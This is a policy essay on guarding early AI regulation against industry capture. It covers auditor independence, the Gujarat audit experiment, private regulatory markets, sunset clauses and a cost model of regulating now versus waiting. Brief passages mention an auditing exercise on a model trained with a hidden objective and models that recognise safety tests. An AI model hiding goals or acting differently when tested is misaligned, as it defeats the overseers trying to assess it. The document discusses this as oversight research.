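It is hard to leave every power over market entry out of a law, because a government may want to stop a dangerous model, and a power to stop models is also a power over entry. Legislators can narrow that power by requiring officials to identify a specific danger in a specific model, publish their reasons and defend them quickly in court. Leaving out powers over entry also does nothing to prevent capture that weakens regulation, since companies may be quite happy with an agency that can do very little.

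Entry control can also return through the market for auditors. In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from January 2029 only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registration should keep out auditors who are incompetent or not independent. But if the first registered firms gain influence over the requirements, they could use those requirements to exclude later firms, and developers would pay more and wait longer for an audit. California limited the potential damage. Legislators made clear in August that a developer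 does not need such an audit to build or operate an AI system in the state, as BSA noted in a letter criticizing SB 813.

### The agency's duties, money and staff

Separating safety regulation from industry promotion removes one reason for an agency to be lenient. The history of nuclear power suggests that separation helps but is not enough, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still missed the warnings before Three Mile Island. Separation can also lead officials to demand more caution than the public would want, because they are held responsible for accidents but get no credit for useful products.

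An agency without the money and technical staff to run its own tests has to trust the companies' results. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, along with independent funding. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that Congress would provide the money. His example is the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. The bureau is short of funds and uses outdated computer systems, even though the controls have often had support from both parties.

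A levy on developers would avoid the yearly fight over the budget, but it could make the agency financially dependent on the industry. Legislators can reduce that risk by fixing the levy's formula in law, so that no company can threaten to withhold its payment. They would also have to send any fines to the general treasury, or the agency would profit from finding violations.

Limits on moves between agency and industry address the risk that an official may go easy on a possible future employer. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and coauthors found in 2015 that government lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission for private practice had generally pursued cases more aggressively than their colleagues, perhaps to show future employers how good they were.

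Strict limits would also make it harder to hire specialists. Suppose an engineer could earn $600,000 a year at an AI developer and $200,000 elsewhere. A two-year ban on working for developers after leaving the agency would cost that engineer $800,000, and many like them would never join. A narrower rule could bar former officials from lobbying their old agency and current officials from handling cases about a recent employer. The agency could still recruit under this rule, but officials would still face most of the temptation to favor developers that might hire them later.

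### A formal role for public-interest groups

In *Tripartism*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite (1991) proposed bringing a third party into the relationship between agency and firm. The agency and the firm deal with each other for years, and both can gain if the firm obeys without a fight and the agency overlooks small mistakes. Ayres and Braithwaite pointed out that the conditions that allow this cooperation also allow capture, because the agency can start to overlook serious violations as well.

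Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting a public-interest group see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and prosecute violations on the same terms as the regulator. Because the group can prosecute, the regulator can no longer promise a firm that it will go unpunished, which can upset a private bargain between them. Companies might try to capture the group instead, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

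The argument is mostly theoretical, but US utility regulation offers a partial test. Most states pay a consumer advocate to argue against electricity companies' requests to raise prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that regulators allowed utilities lower profits in states with an advocate. An advocate for AI safety would have a harder job because risks are more difficult to measure than prices.

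A group with these powers could misuse them. If it opposed AI altogether, it could prosecute developers for trivial mistakes, and small developers could least afford to defend themselves. Full access to information is also risky when a report describes how a model could help someone build a weapon, so the group's staff might need security clearance. Weaker forms of participation can come too late to have much influence. Campaign groups took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice, but by the time they got their own workshop, officials would accept only minor changes.

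### The Gujarat audit experiment

An outside auditor can tell a regulator what a company would prefer to hide, but one who depends on the company for work has a reason to keep quiet. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's potentially most polluting plants had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit that would cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical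 textile plant, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
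- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings. These "back-checks" came without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

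Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in factory smoke. The surprise checks showed that only 41 percent did. Auditors had reported 73 percent of their readings as just below the limit, compared with 19 percent in the surprise checks. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the readings under the old system falsely showed compliance.

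The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore came from the new incentives, not from more honest auditors.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28 percent. Almost all of it came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the proportion of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the way the regulator punished violations. Only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report, because the regulator used its harshest measures, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, in more than 70 percent of cases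 where pollution was over ten times the limit but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The evidence on reporting is stronger than the evidence on pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the measured reduction, which falls by nearly half when the researchers cap the highest 1 percent of readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real. They also introduced most of the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

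Gujarat's regulator approved the changes in 2012 but did not introduce them until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who inspects a plant.

### Auditing AI with few auditors

The Illinois law bars developers from tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, but an auditor that wants to be rehired would still have a reason to please its client. Paying auditors from a central pool would remove much of that pressure, and the arrangement would be easy to copy because a levy on developers could fund it.

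Random assignment would be harder to copy because it requires enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them volunteered than the new system could use. If only three firms can audit a frontier model and one of them already advises the developer, only two are left to choose from at random, and the developer could offer both of them future consulting work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in concentrated markets may protect their reputations more carefully, but add that recent American experience shows this is not reliable without oversight. They also suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit audits of AI companies.

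Back-checks raise two problems when applied to AI audits. Two teams that test the same AI model can reasonably disagree about how dangerous it is, whereas two laboratories that measure smoke from the same chimney should get similar figures. There would also be far fewer audits to check. In Gujarat, if an auditor falsified ten readings, the chance that none of them would be back-checked was only about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰). An AI developer might have one audit a year, so back-checking 20 percent of audits would reach it about once every five years. Rechecking part of every audit would be better.

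A regulator could also test auditors before anyone relies on their reports, by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether they find it. Researchers at Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. The result suggests that even skilled auditors need deep access to the model.

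### Letting private regulators compete

In a regulatory market, the government licenses several private regulators and AI companies choose among them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed this for AI in 2019. The government would set the required results, and private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking that companies achieved them.

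Ball proposes a voluntary version:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may join one of them, meet its safety standards and undergo a yearly audit.
3. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models cannot sue the developer for compensation, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
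4. A private body can withdraw this protection from a developer that breaks its standards, and the commission can revoke the license of a negligent private body.

Ball argues that a single agency would give every interest group one obvious place to lobby. AI companies would lobby it, but so might lawyers, doctors and media companies who want rules that protect their work from AI. With several private regulators, a group that captured one would not control the others, and a developer facing pointless requirements could switch to another. Ball would also deny the commission broad power to make rules, so capturing it would achieve less. To keep the private regulators independent, he suggests making their staff sell shares in AI companies, barring people who recently worked in the industry from their boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from it.

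Firms that can leave a burdensome regulator can also choose a lenient one. American lenders once had some choice between public supervisors. In 2007 the mortgage company Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide needed a rescue the following year, and Congress abolished the office in 2010.

Ball's safeguard is a penalty shared by all of a private regulator's clients. If the commission revokes the regulator's license, they all lose their protection from lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong. Careful companies therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator with a reputation for leniency. The strength of that incentive depends on how likely they think revocation is. Suppose a lenient regulator saves a developer $5 million a year, and losing legal protection would cost it $100 million. If the chance of revocation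 is 2 percent a year, the expected loss is $2 million a year and the lenient regulator is still cheaper. At 10 percent, the expected loss is $10 million and a stricter one is cheaper. The commission might also hesitate to punish a regulator that covered most leading developers, because revoking its license would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

Companies might also lobby for protection from lawsuits even if they cared nothing about better regulation. If the private standards turned out to be weak, the public would have given up a legal remedy and gained little.

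California's SB 813 shows how the public part of such a system can shrink. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal. The version committee staff analyzed in January would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. In August, legislators removed the commission and a plan for the state to develop its own safety standards. BSA welcomed both changes.

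### How to pay a private regulator

Governments can also influence private regulators through payment. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which each regulator either invests in good tests or does cheap work that catches nobody. AI companies can see which option a regulator has chosen, and many learn to behave safely only when the tests are good.

In the main example, good tests cost a regulator 1 unit and catch 60 percent of unsafe companies, and the government's payment is 1.2 units. The table shows what a regulator earns when companies adapt to its choice.

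| The government pays | Regulator with good tests | Regulator doing cheap work |
|---|---|---|
| Only for catching an unsafe company | −1, because companies behave and there is nobody to catch | 0 |
| Always, unless the regulator missed an unsafe company | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 0, because it misses unsafe companies and loses the payment |

Regulators who are paid a bounty each time they catch bad behavior earn nothing when they successfully deter it. They learn to put less effort into their work, and companies go back to taking risks. Paying regulators unless they miss bad behavior rewards deterrence.

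The better scheme can still fail if the market starts in a bad state. When companies are reckless whatever the regulator does, a regulator with good tests has to catch both competing companies to keep its payment. It catches both 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and loses about 0.57 units on average, so it has no reason to invest.

Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to capture. It assumes that the government can discover which unsafe companies a private regulator missed, which requires the government to have its own experts. It also matches companies with regulators, so companies cannot shop for a lenient one. Bova and colleagues report that regulatory markets balance safety against excessive regulation better than direct government control does when risks are uncertain, but that result does not show what would happen if companies could choose their regulators. Assigning regulators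 at random, as Gujarat assigned auditors, would prevent companies from choosing lenient ones, but it would also end the competition for clients that is supposed to make regulatory markets work.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, draw a similar lesson from FINRA, which depends on federal securities law and supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission. They quote the campaign group Better Markets, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. A private system may therefore save the government less work than it appears to.

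### Review dates and sunset clauses

Early AI rules need some way to change as the technology does. Ball notes that some compute thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which improved through a kind of training that nobody had in mind when they set the thresholds. A compulsory review is meant to prevent an outdated threshold from staying in force through neglect. It can fail if legislators ignore the reviewers, and companies can use each review to ask for a threshold that suits them. One answer is to adjust the threshold by a published formula unless officials explain in writing why they want a different one.

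A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. This removes bad rules that would otherwise last because repeal is difficult, but good rules may also lapse because renewal is difficult. Suppose legislators pass only 30 percent of the bills they ought to pass. Then a bad rule without a sunset clause has a 70 percent chance of surviving an attempt to repeal it, and a good rule with one has a 70 percent chance of lapsing. If the two mistakes are equally harmful and nobody renews bad rules, a sunset clause is worth having only when the rule is more likely to be bad than good.

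A legislature may well renew a bad rule instead of letting it expire. A law that protects leading AI companies from competition would have rich defenders at renewal, while a law that imposed costs on them would have rich opponents. Sunset clauses therefore work best against rules with few supporters, such as Utah's digital signature law, and worst against rules that succeed in protecting incumbents from new competitors. They also fit poorly with the closing-window argument. If AI companies are gaining political power, a safeguard that passes in 2027 and expires in 2032 gives them a second chance to defeat it when they are stronger.

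Even a popular program can lapse. From 2007, the US government checked whether high-risk chemical plants were secure against terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the program's legal authority expired.

Legislators could apply the expiry date only to the parts of a law most likely to become outdated or protect incumbents, such as a named test or an antitrust exemption. Companies that benefited from an exemption would then have to win a new vote to keep it, while the basic safety duty would continue. Legislators would need to choose these parts carefully. If an audit requirement might end after three years, for example, few firms would train auditors, and the shortage of auditors would get worse.

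### A worked example: incident reports with outside audits

Incident reporting is a good subject for an early rule because it does not depend on a particular safety test or require anyone's permission to release a model. The California, New York and Illinois laws already include it. A version designed to resist capture might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Specification | How it could fail |
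|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies that spent over $1 billion on AI research and development last year, with a yearly adjustment by formula | A smaller company causes a serious incident |
| Reports | A short report within 72 hours and a full one within 30 days; the agency publishes summaries without details that would help attackers | Companies interpret "incident" narrowly |
| Agency | No duty to promote AI and no power to license developers; it can fine them for hiding incidents | Politicians replace its leaders |
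| Funding | A levy in proportion to revenue, with the formula in the law | Legislators set it too low |
| Auditor | A random draw among qualified firms without ties to the developer, for two years, at a fixed fee from a central pool | Too few firms qualify |
| Back-checks | A second team rechecks 20 percent of the records in every audit, and accurate auditors earn a bonus | The two teams collude |
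| Public-interest group | Security-cleared staff can read every report and ask a court to order enforcement | The group comes to depend on developers' donations |
| Expiry | The spending threshold and the list of incident types lapse after four years, and earlier versions return unless the agency renews them; the duties to report and be audited are permanent | An earlier version is out of date |

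The auditor would mainly compare the incidents a developer reported with its security alerts, customer complaints and internal messages. That is much easier than deciding whether a model is safe. Ordinary accounting and computer security firms could do most of it, which would enlarge the pool from which auditors are randomly drawn.

The agency could also run its own tests. Its staff might pose as customers and attempt a kind of misuse that the developer has promised to detect. If the attempt never appeared in the developer's records, the developer's monitoring would have failed. If it did appear but neither the developer nor the auditor reported it, the agency would have reason to question both.

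Punishing every reported mistake would discourage reporting, so the rule should treat near misses leniently. In American aviation, NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected confidential reports of safety problems since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days. An AI rule could likewise waive penalties for reported incidents that caused no harm, while keeping large fines for concealment.

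The cost would be small for companies of this size. Suppose the rule covers five developers, each audit costs $2 million, and back-checks and agency staff cost another $10 million, bringing the total to $20 million a year. If the five have combined revenue of $500 billion and split the cost in proportion to revenue, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay only $20,000 through the levy.

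The definition of an incident would probably attract the most lobbying, because narrowing it would reduce the number of reports without visibly changing the duty to report. The agency could make this harder by recalculating earlier years' totals under any definition it proposed. If a new definition would have removed half of last year's reports, the public-interest group and the press could ask why before it took effect.

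## Weighing the risk of capture against the cost of delay

No design can guarantee that an early AI rule will escape capture, so legislators still have to decide whether to pass one now or wait until they know more. The industry may turn an early rule to its own purposes and keep it that way for decades, but legislators who wait may no longer be able to pass anything. A short calculation shows which facts the decision depends on, though nobody can yet measure most of them.

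### A simple comparison

Suppose a captured rule costs the public C each year, for instance through higher prices and products that nobody launches, and lasts T years. It also gives less protection than a sound rule would. If having no safeguard at all would cost L, and capture destroys a share v of the protection, the total cost of a captured rule is

K = C × T + v × L

A legislature that acts now faces a probability p that the industry captures the rule, so acting costs p × K on average. A legislature that waits accepts some harm, h, during the delay. There is then a chance, w, that the window has closed and the public bears the whole loss L. If the window is still open, the legislature passes a rule and the industry captures it with probability q. Waiting therefore costs

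h + w × L + (1 − w) × q × K

The values in this example are illustrative, not estimates, and the units could be billions of dollars. Suppose the risk of capture is 40 percent now and 20 percent later. A captured rule costs 1 a year for 40 years, roughly as long as American transport regulation lasted, and destroys half the protection. Having no safeguard costs 200, and the delay itself does no harm. The cost of capture, K, is then 40 + 100 = 140, and the expected cost of acting now is 0.4 × 140 = 56. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 140 = 28 if the window stays open and costs 200 if it closes. If w is the probability that it closes, the expected cost of waiting is 28 + 172w. Acting now is cheaper if w is above 28/172, or about 16 percent.

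| Change to the example | Average cost of acting now | Acting is cheaper if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 16 percent |
| Captured rule lasts 5 years (T = 5) | 42 | 12 percent |
| Delay does some harm (h = 10) | 56 | 10 percent |
| Captured rule gives no protection (v = 1) | 96 | 32 percent |
| Having no safeguard costs less (L = 50) | 26 | 35 percent |
| Having no safeguard costs much less (L = 20) | 20 | Never |

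Shortening a captured rule's life from 40 years to 5 makes little difference in the main example, because most of K is lost protection. The change matters much more when the danger is smaller. With L at 50, it lowers the threshold from 35 to 14 percent.

L also determines whether a captured rule is worse than no rule, a situation Carpenter and Moss call strong capture. In the main example, a captured rule leads to a loss of 140 and having no rule leads to a loss of 200, so the captured rule is still worth keeping. If L is 50, a captured rule leads to a loss of 65, and the public would be better off without it. Acting early can still be right in that case, because there is a 60 percent chance that the industry fails to capture the rule. If L is 20, acting early leads to an average loss of 20, the same as if there were certain to be no safeguard, so waiting is better as long as there is any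 chance that the window stays open.

Two people who agree completely about lobbying can still disagree about when to regulate AI if one thinks advanced AI is far more dangerous than the other does.

### What the calculation leaves out

The most serious omission is that an industry strong enough to block new rules might also get sound early ones repealed. Suppose that whenever the window closes, the industry has an even chance of repealing a sound early rule. This adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 200 × w to the expected loss from acting, and the threshold for w rises from 16 to 25 percent. If repeal is certain, it rises to 54 percent. The closing-window argument therefore also depends on existing safeguards being harder to remove than new ones are to block. That is often true of statutes, but not always, as the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules shows.

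The probabilities are also unlikely to be independent. If AI companies become powerful enough to close the window, they will probably have more influence over any law that does pass, so q is likely to be high when w is high. The calculation also assigns no cost to a sound rule, but real rules cost money to obey and can entrench a poor method in law even without lobbying.

Averaging also gives a 1 percent chance of losing 20,000 the same weight as a certain loss of 200. Someone who thinks governments should be especially careful about catastrophes would give more weight to the chance of the larger loss. That favors acting early, unless the rule itself could cause a catastrophe, for example by leaving a less careful country in the lead.

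### Does waiting make capture less likely?

In this calculation, the case for waiting depends on q being lower than p. If the risk of capture stays at 40 percent, waiting gains nothing, and any chance that the window closes makes waiting worse. If the risk rises to 50 percent, waiting loses 70 even if the window is certain to stay open.

To be worthwhile, delay must also reduce the risk of capture by a large amount. If there is a 10 percent chance that the window closes, delay must cut the risk of capture from 40 percent to below about 29 percent. If the chance of closure is 20 percent, delay must cut the risk to below about 14 percent. Once the chance of closure passes 28 percent, acting now is better even if later legislators could rule out capture altogether.

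Dickinson, drawing on Metcalf, lists three conditions that make an industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, a gap between what companies and regulators know, and a concentration of resources. Time could narrow the knowledge gap if governments train testers and independent researchers publish better methods, but a government that waits ten years without hiring anyone will know little more than it does now. Meanwhile, innovation shows no sign of slowing, and the rising cost of training runs tends to concentrate resources further.

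Companies are meanwhile spending money on politics. AIAL describes a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies favorable to the industry. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The digital industry's lobbying budget in Brussels has also grown. Spending doesn't prove influence, but companies probably won't be easier to resist when they have more money and more customers.

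AI companies' opponents may also grow stronger. Ball expects AI to threaten the incomes of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, all of whom can lobby. They might limit the AI companies' influence, as publishers did over copyright in the EU, or capture the rules for their own benefit. A serious accident could also bring back public attention, which on Weingast's theory lets a captured agency recover.

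The historical evidence is mixed. The airlines obtained protection when their industry was barely a decade old, while the railways gained most of theirs more than thirty years after the first federal law regulating them. The assumption that q is below p is therefore plausible only if the government uses the delay to build its own expertise. If it simply postpones the question, q seems more likely to be above p.

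### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a more general argument for waiting. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work, studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness. Development is permanent, but preserved land can still be developed later. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has an extra benefit, called quasi-option value, because they can still act on what they learn.

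A permanent licensing system for AI might be worth 100 if the technology proves very dangerous and might do 60 of harm if it doesn't. If the two outcomes are equally likely, adopting the system now is worth 20 on average. Legislators who could wait a year and learn whether the technology is very dangerous would adopt the system only if it is, which is worth 50 on average, or 30 more than acting now. Waiting becomes the worse choice if a year without the system would do more than 60 of damage in the dangerous case.

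The result changes if legislators can easily repeal the system. If a year of unnecessary licensing costs only 5, adopting it now is worth 47.5 on average, and waiting is better only if the delay would do less than 5 of damage. Option value favors whichever choice is easier to undo, which is not always waiting. A government that limits pollution can lift the limit if it learns the damage was slight, but it cannot bring back an ecosystem that has died. Similarly, no one can recall an AI model's weights once its developer has published them.

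The OECD notes that a policy's costs, like the harm it is meant to prevent, may be irreversible. Trucking permits worth millions of dollars are a good example of such costs. Regulating AI early and delaying both involve irreversible steps, so irreversibility alone does not settle which is better.

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) examines the same choice between acting early and waiting in climate policy. Waiting can be best when knowledge arrives quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favor early action. AI technology and the research on it are both moving fast, but models that recognize safety tests make it slower to learn how safe they are, which is an important part of that research.

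The original argument also assumed that knowledge arrives whatever people decide, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". That assumption fits AI regulation badly, because some early rules, such as mandatory incident reporting, give legislatures information they would not otherwise get.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this idea to companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company that runs a small pilot learns how to use the technology and can still decide later, while one that simply waits can also decide later but learns nothing about its own operations. The comparison with regulation is limited because, as the paper's review of earlier research points out, an option is worth having only if its owner can really use it later. A company can approve its own second phase, but a legislature that starts with a light rule may find that companies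 can block a stricter one.

### How fast to adopt a technology that might be dangerous

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a related problem, the use of AI across an economy in which each sector chooses between an old, safe technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The damage is greater if the technology has become more capable by then, and some sectors will be unable to switch back to the old one.

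Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In a worked example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8 percent.

A sector should adopt the new technology once its yearly gain exceeds its expected yearly loss from getting stuck. The yearly chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent × 5 percent, or 1 percent, and a disaster would leave half the sectors using the technology unable to switch back. The yearly gain must therefore exceed 0.5 percent of what the sector would lose by getting stuck. After 20 years without a disaster, this threshold falls to about 0.2 percent. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt first, and the rest should follow as confidence grows.

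Adoption is very slow in the example. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster progress calls for more caution here because potential damage grows along with capability. The benefits of a fast-growing technology also lie mostly in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of their value.

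Companies adopt too fast in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector's use could correct this if officials knew enough to set each rate. A single tax on all sectors would slow adoption but could not change which sectors went first. A simpler policy would let low-risk sectors choose freely and keep the new technology out of the most dangerous ones until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some version of this policy is always better than leaving companies alone.

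Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports early, temporary restrictions on the most dangerous uses, but it gives weaker support to early AI law in general. The model concerns when people should use a technology, not when legislators should regulate it, and its regulator is honest and has some idea which sectors are dangerous. If companies could lobby, they would press officials to classify their own sectors as low-risk. Acemoglu and Lensman also urge caution about their conclusions, noting that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else can prevent misuse, and that the chance to learn about safe use might justify experiments in a few sectors.

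The economist Joshua Gans concludes instead that, in many scenarios, holding developers liable after harm occurs works better than restricting them in advance. Courts have the advantage of acting on known harm instead of forecasts, but liability works less well for catastrophes. A developer with $50 billion in assets that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for only 5 percent of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

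### The case for acting and the case for waiting

Advocates of early action can point out that a competent regulator takes years to build. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments need time to recruit scarce experts and set up secure testing, and that a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be too late. Because Winter and Bullock also worry about overregulation, their argument is a useful concession to advocates of early action.

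The government can also control AI companies while a law is delayed. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI executives who had supported President Trump's deregulation came to consider his improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. These executives had an interest in complaining, but the export-control order against Anthropic shows that officials without a suitable law may use an unsuitable one, with fewer procedures to expose favoritism. A fair assessment would compare an early statute with that kind of discretion, not with an unregulated market.

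Legislators also can't assume that they will be able to act when they want to. In September 2026 several leading AI companies were asking for rules, yet PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that their warnings had met political intransigence in Washington. If Congress is slow to pass rules that part of the industry wants, it is unlikely to move faster on rules that the whole industry opposes.

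People who favor waiting argue first that governments predict technology badly. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which the spread of personal computers made largely obsolete almost at once. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, DeepSeek built a leading reasoning model on its V3 model, whose final training run had cost a small fraction of that amount. If the governor had signed the bill, its supporters would have needed a new one to cover such models, and companies would have had another chance to weaken the rest of the law.

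Those who favor waiting can add that captured rules have a record of lasting a long time, while the shrinking opportunity to regulate is still a forecast. They can also argue that if AI companies will soon be able to defeat any safeguard, the companies will be able to defeat the early ones too, leaving only the rules that suit them. Some supporters of regulation share this worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) disagrees with Trump that AI needs no regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

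This last argument is powerful against licensing, which rich companies might defend for decades, but much weaker against a disclosure law. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new trunk airline in 40 years, but the board could keep new airlines out only because Congress had given it control over entry.

### Weak rules, false assurance and federal override

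A rule that lobbyists have weakened may still be worth passing. If it costs little and keeps a fifth of the intended protection, it saves 40 of the 200 in the main example. Advocates who reject it because they wanted a stronger rule could end up with no rule at all.

A weak rule does harm if people mistake it for a strong one. Hospitals might check a model less carefully because they believe the government has tested it, or voters might stop asking for a better law. In the calculation, v then rises above 1, meaning the public is less protected than it would be without the rule. With v at 1.2, the loss is 280 under a captured rule, compared with 200 under no rule, and the threshold for w rises to 39 percent.

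The White House accord of September 2026 carries some of this risk, although it is not a law. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*, report that the president praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" before details of the accord were available. He promised the same day never to stifle the technology's growth. An accord like this could make legislation seem unnecessary. But Congress was already in no hurry two weeks before the accord, so its inaction since is poor evidence that the accord reassured anyone.

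A federal law can also reduce protection by overriding stronger state laws. Suppose the states' rules prevent 60 of the 200 in losses and a new federal law would prevent 20. The federal law might help a little if it were added to the state rules, but if it replaced them, losses would rise by 40, from 140 to 180.

Congress has been considering such trades. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress passed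 the draft in early 2027, the bar would last until early 2030 and, if it covered Illinois's law, could block the first two years of the state's audits. Companies would at least have to win another vote to keep the bar after three years.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws but also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. If they drop the blocking power but keep the override, the bill could be weaker than the state laws it replaces. Comparing the final bill with those laws, provision by provision, would show whether it is.

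### When companies warn of capture

Companies can use the fear of capture to avoid rules altogether. AIAL found that the most common arguments for the industry in news articles were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, and harms the national interest. A warning about capture supports the same conclusion but sounds like concern for the public. Mistral and other European start-ups warned of capture while seeking lighter duties for themselves.

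*Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports David Sacks's charge that Anthropic was behind state laws that hurt start-ups. This charge is harder to judge. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack perplexing and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. The Decoder also describes Sacks as a venture capitalist, so both men had an interest in the dispute.

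The content of the laws is better evidence of who was right than the motives of the people arguing about them. California had just passed SB 53, whose main duties do not apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue, so that law probably could not have done much damage to start-ups. Other state bills, such as the one Texas considered, would have applied to many small businesses, and Sacks's complaint fits those better.

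Readers can test a warning about capture by asking what its author would accept instead. Someone who opposes a license because it protects incumbents, but supports disclosure by large developers and a well-funded testing agency, has a consistent position. A critic who raises the same objection to every proposal, including those that exempt small firms and don't restrict who can enter the market, is probably objecting to regulation itself. Companies that ask for rules should face the same skepticism. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, so people who look only for rules that protect incumbents could miss the more common danger.

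### Which measures can come first

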